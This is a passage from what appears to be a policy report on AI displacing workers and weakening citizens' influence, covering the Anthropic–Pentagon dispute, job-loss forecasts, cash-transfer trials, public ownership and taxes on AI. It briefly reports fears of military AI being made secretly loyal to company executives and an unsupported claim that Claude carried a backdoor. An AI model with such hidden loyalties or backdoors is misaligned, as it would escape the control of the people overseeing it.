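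Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces terms the government dislikes. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, disagrees. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that courts should review national security decisions but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses.

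Both rulings can stand, because they concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

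### Who had bargaining power

Anthropic's power to keep its two limits depended on how much the department needed Claude. Hegseth showed that the need was real when he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", threatened to compel the company to supply it, and allowed six months to replace it. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department stopped using Claude more than a month after its deadline.

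But the department could find substitutes. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By the end of August, the department's AI portal offered Grok and ChatGPT as well as Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). This fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that those who resist handing over control are replaced by those who don't. It is only one case, though, and the new suppliers may have kept some limits. OpenAI said its deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as theatre in a memo to his staff.

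The dispute also shows that a company's refusal can be easier to get around than that of soldiers. An army that wants to fire on a crowd needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and it can't replace them all in a few months. If it relied on AI, it might need only one supplier to agree, and if that supplier refused, several others could take its place.

A refusal that a developer builds into a model has similar limits as a protection against coups. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, a government that disliked such a refusal could treat it as a supply chain risk. A government could also require such refusals, but one that planned to abuse its power would be the least likely to do so. That is a good reason for a legislature to set the rule instead.

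Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a "veto power" over the military also has some merit. Company executives are unelected, and if they had the last word on when an army could fight, citizens would lose influence in a different way. One of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's main fears is that such people might secretly make military AI loyal to themselves. The department raised the possibility of backdoors, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had one, and the government later backed away from the claim.

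The surveillance limit would have protected ordinary Americans, but they had no part in the negotiations. Civil liberties groups could only support Anthropic from outside, as the ACLU and CDT did in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). A limit that Congress wrote into law would apply to every supplier, and officials couldn't remove it by changing a contract. Congress has imposed such limits before, including in 2015, when it ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records two years after the public learned about it.

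### Security, secrecy and the EU's exemption

Someone who worries mainly about foreign threats may want the government to adopt AI quickly and say little about it. Both can be sensible, because an army that adopts AI slowly may lose, and an enemy who knew how a targeting system worked could fool it. But someone who worries about losing human influence would want to know how often officers reject the system's recommendations, and whether they have time to read them. An army could measure both, but the public would probably never see the results.

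The European Union's 2024 AI Act is an example of how law deals with this conflict. Police may use live facial recognition on a crowd only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. But Article 2(3) exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates it. An intelligence agency could therefore use the same software on the same crowd without following the Act. If police then used that system to look for shoplifters, the Act would apply.

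The exemption follows from the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind intelligence agencies. In 2020 the EU's own court also ruled that governments could make phone companies keep everyone's traffic and location records only during a serious threat to national security, and only for a limited time.

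Still, the exemption removes the Act's protections from the uses of AI that could most directly reduce a government's need for its people's consent. A government also initially decides what counts as national security, and a person who doesn't know that an agency is watching her is unlikely to challenge that decision. The rest of the Act doesn't deal with displacement either. It has rules for AI that helps firms choose whom to hire, but those rules don't require firms to hire anyone.

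### The state that pays and the state that watches

Civil liberties can conflict with protection from displacement too. If wages collapsed, a government would need to tax the owners of AI and pay everyone else. To do that, it would have to know who owns what, identify every recipient and stop people from claiming twice. Civil libertarians have good reasons to distrust a state that holds so much information about people.

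India has faced this problem on a large scale with Aadhaar, which gives more than a billion people an identity number linked to their fingerprints and irises. The government uses the system to pay benefits. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare but stopped private companies from demanding it. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that fingerprint checks for subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand reduced benefits by about 10% for people who had not already linked an identity number to their ration card. Losing this food could leave a family with no other income hungry.

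In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined tax, housing, benefits and other records to look for people likely to commit welfare fraud. The government had used it in poor neighbourhoods. The court found that SyRI violated the right to private life and that the public could not check how it worked.

These cases concerned people who depended on the state while most other citizens worked and paid taxes. If nearly everyone depended on it, the same databases would cover nearly everyone, and officials could threaten any critic's income. That would be an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden."

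Some programmes require the state to know less about people than others. A payment that depends on income requires the state to keep checking what people earn, and perhaps whom they live with. An equal payment to everyone requires only proof that a person exists and hasn't already been paid. The equal payment costs more, so the government would have to collect more tax, but it could collect much of that from a small number of AI companies instead of investigating millions of households.

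## Forecasts and opinion surveys

Most of the argument over these risks is about what will happen as AI improves, and court rulings and payroll records only describe the present. Economists, executives and professional forecasters have said what they expect, and pollsters have asked the public. These expectations are weaker evidence than records of what has already happened.

### The economists' letter

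On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published an open letter. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the letter, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

The signatories of the four-sentence letter write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in much less time, and that it could bring both "large-scale job displacement" and major gains in living standards (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). They call for institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" (Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

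This covers the first two links of the argument and perhaps part of the third. The signatories don't mention bargaining power, political influence or permanent loss, or say who should steer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed, came closer in a separate statement, where he called for "collective, democratic choices".

The letter shows that many leading economists take large-scale displacement seriously. Daron Acemoglu signed it, though he had estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total productivity by less than 1% over a decade. But the signatories wrote only that these things "may" or "could" happen, so people with very different forecasts could sign it. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected a loss and three a gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now*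 (2026).

Some signatories also have a financial interest in AI. They include executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action*. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. These companies benefit when people believe that AI will be powerful, but that doesn't explain why a sceptic like Acemoglu signed.

### Dario Amodei's prediction

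The best-known forecast of job losses came from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025) reports his view that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

The deadline for Amodei's forecast therefore falls between May 2026 and May 2030. The early date has passed, and *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. It would have to more than double to reach even 10% by May 2030. A panel surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expects about 4.4% in mid-2027, and even the most pessimistic quarter of the panel expects only about 4.7%. Amodei could still be right, but the unemployment rate shows no sign of it so far.

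The other part of the prediction is harder to check because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. Payroll records show employment falling among the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI, but by about 11% rather than the predicted half.

Amodei has also changed his emphasis. In May 2026 he said that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". A month later Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year.

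Critics accuse Amodei of hyping his own product. He told Axios that the government could take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models and redistribute it, which would cost Anthropic money. The suggestion is some evidence that he is sincere, though much weaker evidence than actually paying such a tax would be.

Amodei also went further than the economists' letter, telling Axios that the balance of power in a democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". This is the fourth link, but he gave no date or probability for it.

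### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and participants could change answers that contradicted each other.

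Participants first estimated the chances of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance.

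Participants then forecast the US economy, both overall and under each scenario. These are the median forecasts for 2050:

| | Recent value | Economists, overall | Economists, if AI progress is rapid | AI experts, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62% | 58% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
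| Labour share | 55% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $81,000 | $93,000 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

With rapid AI progress, the typical household would be richer, but workers would receive a smaller share of a larger economy, which is a mild form of relative disempowerment. Superforecasters' median forecasts, including 4% growth and 55% of adults in the labour force, were mostly close to the economists'.

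The unemployment forecast leaves out most of the expected job loss, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If 55% of adults were in the labour force and 6% of those were unemployed, about 52% of adults would have jobs, compared with about 59% now. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest to other trends such as an ageing population.

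There is also a lot of uncertainty around the medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 45% to 65%. A rate of 65% would mean AI had no visible effect, while 45% would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how capable it would become. Cunningham, one of the letter's organisers, had argued that the disagreement was mainly about capability. If Karger and colleagues are right, better tests of AI would settle only a small part of the dispute, and evidence about how firms use AI would settle more.

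These forecasts are much milder than the predictions of models in which machines can do every task and wages collapse. Economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030 but a weaker one for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to adopt machines that were already as cheap and reliable as people.

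The probabilities also look out of date. The best models can already finish some software tasks that take a person a working week. They still can't do many of these tasks reliably, but they have come close to part of the moderate scenario four years early, so a 39% chance of slow progress now seems too high.

The sample is another weakness. The institute invited 4,866 experts, but fewer than 150 completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the institute had classed as well known. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference to most of the results, but it can't correct for a greater interest in AI among those who agreed to take part.

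### How well such forecasts have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about world politics that were settled within about a year, and their skill at those questions may not carry over to forecasting the economy 25 years ahead.

Short-term forecasts about AI have missed in both directions. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute survey, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

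Managers overestimated how quickly firms would replace people with AI, whereas forecasters underestimated what AI can do. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a business survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), and 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to infer job losses directly from progress in AI.

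Small changes in wording can also produce very different forecasts. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some when machines would outperform people at every task and others when machines would do so in every occupation. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be almost the same. They are 69 years apart, so the researchers probably don't have a firm view on either question.

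### What the public expects and what workers report

Americans have become much more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In March 2026, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 7% expected an increase. Among adults born in 1997 or later, 81% expected a decrease. The pollster interviewed 1,397 randomly selected adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise.

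A Pew survey of 37 countries found that more people expect AI to cut jobs than to add them, especially in rich countries (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

People are less worried about their own jobs than about the job market. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that when Gallup asked about technology in general, 27% were worried, up seven points. These answers are consistent with the gloomier ones about the job market. If AI eliminated one job in ten, people who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would most workers who expected to keep theirs.

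In *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, the sociologist Jeff Dixon (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 US workers that YouGov ran for him between 30 July and 4 August. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion.

The 3% figure represents fewer than 40 people, so a few careless answers could change it noticeably. More importantly, Dixon surveyed only people with jobs, so he missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. His question also couldn't detect the fall in hiring of young people that payroll records show.

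Surveys of people who have been laid off give very different results. In Gallup data, 1% named AI or automation as the main reason (Revell, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, 2026). In a survey by Resume Genius, which sells tools for writing job applications, 53% believed that AI had played a role, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it (CPA Practice Advisor, *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role*, 2026). A "main reason" is a much stricter test than "a role", and workers often can't know why their employer chose to lay them off.

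Employers should know more, though they may not be candid. In August 2026, 4% of the service firms surveyed by the New York Fed (2026) said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, and no manufacturers said so. This fits the workers' accounts better than the public's expectations, although the figure for service firms was up from 1% a year earlier.

### Young mathematicians

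Expecting to lose work can change what people do before they lose any. Three graduate students in MIT's mathematics department anonymously surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 universities. Almost 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). They answered before Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

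The 70% figure does not measure job loss, because it includes people whose chance of staying fell only slightly and some who plan to leave but won't. The questionnaire also began inside one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to see it and reply.

Even so, the survey is unusually direct evidence for two of the pressures Kulveit and colleagues describe. One is that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If many young mathematicians leave, universities will have fewer people who can check or direct what AI produces. The other is competition. More than half of the respondents who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

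### Questions about human control

Karger and colleagues asked about growth, work, wealth and life satisfaction, but none of the outcomes they discuss measures political influence or human control. Economists expected average life satisfaction in 2050 to be 6.5 out of 10 with rapid AI progress and 6.7 with slow progress. People could report either level of satisfaction without having any say in how their country is run.

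Grace and colleagues asked some of the AI researchers they surveyed how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%. The question bears on the fifth link, but it combines extinction with disempowerment and doesn't separate a sudden takeover from a gradual loss of influence. It also covers only outcomes caused by inability to control AI, so a researcher who expected people to lose influence while every AI system did as its owner asked might reasonably have answered 0%.

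The public survey question closest to loss of human influence is about representation. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that in March 2026, 47% of Americans said the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37% a year earlier. Another 5% said they did, and most of the rest said they didn't know enough to judge. The answers show growing distrust of AI developers, but people who distrust them may still believe that voting can restrain them.

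## Evidence on proposed remedies

Most proposals for dealing with displacement aim to replace lost income. That would not necessarily preserve people's influence, because a government can pay its citizens well and still ignore them. Each remedy therefore has to be judged on both income and influence, and the evidence about income is much better.

### Cash payments

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most generous American trials of cash payments. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, organised the trial. It randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900, so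 the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

People who received $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The share who were working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower. For each dollar received, a household's other income fell by about 28 cents, leaving it 72 cents better off. People mostly used the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs. They felt better in the first year, but the improvement then disappeared.

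*Guaranteed Income Pilots* (Landry, 2024) combined results from several American trials and found no appreciable average effect on work. Many of those trials paid less or ended sooner than the OpenResearch trial. Surveys may also miss part of the effect, since employment records in the OpenResearch trial showed a larger drop in work than its surveys did.

Cash payments slightly reduce how much people work, but that would matter much less if AI did most of the work. A bigger limitation is that the OpenResearch payments supplemented wages rather than replacing them. A household that lost its entire $29,900 income and received $12,000 instead would have 60% less income.

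The same trial is a rare test of whether money changes people's politics. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on voting or other political participation. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the usual gap in turnout between richer and poorer people. Trust in government and support for democracy didn't change either. Recipients did become slightly fonder of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that this was because they were in a better mood.

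Because the money came from non-profits, the trial can't show how people would treat a government that paid them and could stop paying. A Finnish experiment comes closer to testing this. In 2017 and 2018 the state paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as their ordinary benefits. They didn't have to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) found that this raised turnout in local elections by about 3 percentage points, from 36%. The effect lasted into national elections after the payments had ended.

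The increase came mainly from people who stayed unemployed, and so had little or no extra money. Hirvonen and colleagues think the lack of conditions on the payments made recipients trust the political system more. This is good evidence against the idea that living on public money must make people politically passive. It doesn't show that a government would listen to recipients, particularly if nearly everyone depended on it for an income.

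### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund that voters created in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue. According to *Fiscal Policy* (Johnston, 2026), a summary of a public debate about the fund, someone who received every payment would have collected about $54,000 over 43 years. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. They think people's extra spending created enough local jobs to offset any reduction in work.

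The dividend may also raise voter turnout. It arrives about a month before election day, and James, Rivera and Smith (2022) estimate in *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout* that a 10% larger payment raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among young people, poor people and racial minorities.

In 1999 Alaska asked voters whether it could use part of the Alaska Permanent Fund to balance the state budget, and 83% said no, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker in 2016 cut the transfer that pays for the fund's dividend from $1.36 billion to $696 million, according to a court judgment published by FindLaw. The state's supreme court ruled that the legal formula for the dividend did not bind the legislature.

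Legislators have fought over the amount every year since. In 2026 they set it at $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). McCabe, a state representative whose attempt to restore the full payment failed 23 to 17, said the formula would have given each person about $3,800. Another representative, Will Stapp, received abusive messages after voting for a $1,500 dividend.

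A payment that almost every voter receives is politically difficult to cut, but Alaska's politicians still cut the dividend by more than two-thirds. Their reason was understandable, since a full dividend would have left much less for schools, police and roads. A similar cut would do far more harm to people whose whole income came from the payment than it did to Alaskans, most of whom have jobs or other income.

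The Center for Global Development has argued that universal dividends give people a reason to watch how the government manages public money. Alaskans certainly watch the dividend, but in the debate that Johnston summarised, state senator Robert Myers complained that legislators hold yearly hearings on oil income and almost none on the private economy, because the state hardly taxes it. This is one politician's opinion, but the pattern he describes is close to what the fourth link predicts, and the dividend has not prevented it.

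### Public ownership of AI

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, such a fund could make everyone a shareholder. The size it needs depends on a simple formula:

fund = yearly payment × number of people ÷ yearly return

The United States has roughly 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year, as in the OpenResearch trial, would cost $3.24 trillion. Covering that from investment returns would require a fund of about $65 trillion at a 5% return, or about $81 trillion at 4%, which is nearly half of everything American households own. The lower return may be more realistic, since Alaska's adviser found that withdrawing 5% a year would often have exceeded what the state's fund earned after inflation.

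Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much smaller fund in June 2026. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales hand over half their shares. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay every American about $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. These figures are consistent with each other, but big technology companies usually pay out much less than 5% of their value, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments.

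The fund would pay most when people needed it most. If AI replaced most workers and the companies' shares became ten times as valuable, it could pay each person about $10,000. Public ownership is therefore reasonable but imperfect insurance. Competition might push down AI companies' profits and leave the gains with landowners or chipmakers.

The public would own the shares, but a commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote them. According to the proposal, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, the commission would use the votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people". The Congressional Research Service notes that the government would also get seats on company boards, and that companies or shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. A president with loyal commissioners could gain great power over the whole industry, which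 is one of the dangers that public ownership is supposed to reduce.

Government ownership also creates a conflict of interest. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warns that a government with shares in the leading firms may protect them from competitors. The government might also hesitate to stop those firms from replacing workers, since every restriction would shrink the public's cheques.

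One option is for the government to share in a company's financial returns without controlling it. When the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. This limits political interference, but it also gives the public little say in what the company does.

Another proposed remedy is to give shares to individuals. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes an idea within the Trump administration to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts that Congress created for children in 2025. The government already puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year after inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years and could then provide $120 a year. The shares would have to be worth far more than that amount to replace a wage.

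People can also sell what they own. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many soon sold them cheaply to buyers who built up large holdings. Alaskans can't sell their right to future dividends, which keeps ownership spread out but leaves them dependent on the legislature.

### Taxing AI when wages shrink

Public payments need public revenue, and most governments get much of theirs from taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, draw on *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. In its model, the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP, is

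s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, but only 18% when the labour share is 20%. Real governments collect much less than the maximum, but they would still have to find other sources of revenue as the labour share fell.

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption while people still do most of the consuming. Such a tax applies to shareholders' spending as well as workers', and doesn't discourage investment. But if most people lived on public payments, taxing their purchases would only take back part of what the government had given them. The rest of the revenue would have to come from the owners of AI, who might spend little of their income and reinvest the rest. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would eventually have to tax AI capital itself, once AI systems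 used much of the economy's output.

Irwin and colleagues proposed a more specific tax in March 2026. AI companies usually charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Their token tax would be a percentage of that charge. If a customer's bill is $100 and the rate is 10%, the AI company would owe $10 to the government of the country where the customer is.

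The cloud companies that run the models would check how many tokens each AI company had sold. If they couldn't verify the number, the government would charge a standard tax for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors could inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two kinds of check reliably. A firm that ran a free model on its own computers could avoid the tax.

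The main advantage of taxing AI companies by customer location is that customers are harder to move than profits. An AI company can transfer its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and record its profits there, but doing so does not move its customers in Argentina. Countries without AI companies of their own could therefore collect the tax.

However, countries might not be allowed to keep such a tax. Canada dropped a similar tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In January 2026 more than 140 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from central parts of a 15% global minimum tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, since a bloc such as the EU is harder to threaten than one small country.

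Economists have a more basic objection to taxing AI as an input. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with good enough taxes on final goods should leave businesses' inputs untaxed, because taxing inputs leads firms to produce less efficiently. A hospital might, for example, make less use of software that catches dosing errors if that software were taxed.

Irwin and colleagues accept this argument and would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else. The exemption avoids the waste but also covers most of the AI that replaces workers. Even without the exemption, if a law firm spends $20 on tokens to draft a $2,000 contract, a 10% token tax would raise $2, while a 10% tax on the contract would raise $200. An ordinary consumption tax therefore looks much more useful than a token tax for replacing lost revenue.

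The case for taxing automation is stronger where the existing tax system already favours automation. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at about 25% to 34%, but software and equipment at about 5%. A firm may therefore replace a worker with a machine even if the machine is no cheaper before tax. Cutting taxes on work would reduce this bias without making AI more expensive, though the government would need to raise the money elsewhere.

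None of these taxes would do much for ordinary people's influence. In Weigel's Congolese experiment, people demanded more from their government after it asked them to pay taxes. A tax that AI companies paid on their behalf probably wouldn't have that effect, and it would make the government more dependent on the companies.

### Keeping people in charge

Governments can require that a person make certain decisions. EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made only by a machine, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The main value of such rules is that a person can still refuse to approve a decision. They also keep some people in work, though probably far fewer than AI could displace.

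Requiring a person to sign off on a decision doesn't guarantee that they will think about it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed off on them in batches. Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people generally can't provide the oversight those policies require. Rules would work better if they also limited how many cases one person could handle in a day.

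Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition applies here too, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. American railways agreed in 1937 to keep employing firemen on diesel engines, even though diesels, unlike steam engines, had no fire to tend. By 1963 the railways were losing business to lorries, and an arbitration board let them phase out about 90% of the firemen's jobs on freight and yard trains.

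Rules that require human involvement can survive competition when all competitors must follow them. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, and its petrol stations compete mainly with one another under the same rule. The cost of human review is also small relative to the value of an important decision. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and needs six minutes, each review costs $10, which is trivial for a mortgage but unaffordable for an advert that earns a tenth of a cent. Competition is therefore a much stronger objection to human control of high-speed trading or air defence than to human judges. Rules requiring human control of such trading or air defence would need international agreement.

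Acemoglu and others favour steering AI towards helping workers. Governments could fund research on AI tools that do this and buy them for schools and hospitals. Solar power is an encouraging precedent, since subsidies helped cut the price of panels by about 90% during the 2010s, and many buyers then chose them because they were cheap. However, subsidising solar power did not stop people from burning coal, and subsidising AI that helps nurses would not stop companies from building AI that replaces them. The two kinds of AI are also hard to separate, since the same tool can help one nurse and replace another.

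AI representatives that bargain and argue for individuals could let people keep some influence even if they had no work. But some evidence now supports Kulveit's prediction that people with weaker AI would lose to those with stronger AI. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models buy and sell products on people's behalf, and found that the choice of model significantly changed how good a deal each side got.

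### What governments have done

By late 2026 governments had done more to study displacement than to prepare for it. These are some of the main measures:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires human oversight of high-risk AI | Law since 2024; in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
| Trump Accounts | Invest $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028 | Law since July 2025 |
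| New York's layoff notices | Ask employers whether automation was a reason | In use since March 2025 |
| California's "No Robo Bosses" bill | Would have stopped employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire people | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Would make large US companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on jobs | Introduced in November 2025 and sent to a Senate committee |
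| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Would give the public half of large AI companies | Introduced in June 2026 |

Public ownership has some support in both parties. Trump has discussed government stakes with AI companies, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), but nobody had published any details by July. Altman has offered the government a stake in OpenAI and suggested that other companies do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Altman mainly wants government contracts or better relations with Trump.

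Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the job-reporting bill. Companies would have to tell the Department of Labor every three months how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired because of it, and how many jobs they had decided not to fill. The last number would be especially useful, because payroll records suggest that weak hiring is hurting young people, which a count of layoffs would miss.

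Employer reporting on how AI affects jobs could help people organise while employers still need them, though it doesn't replace lost income. Reliable answers are hard to get. A firm may not know whether it would have filled a job without AI, and it has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing number. When New York began asking employers whether automation was behind their mass layoffs, none ticked the box in the first few months.
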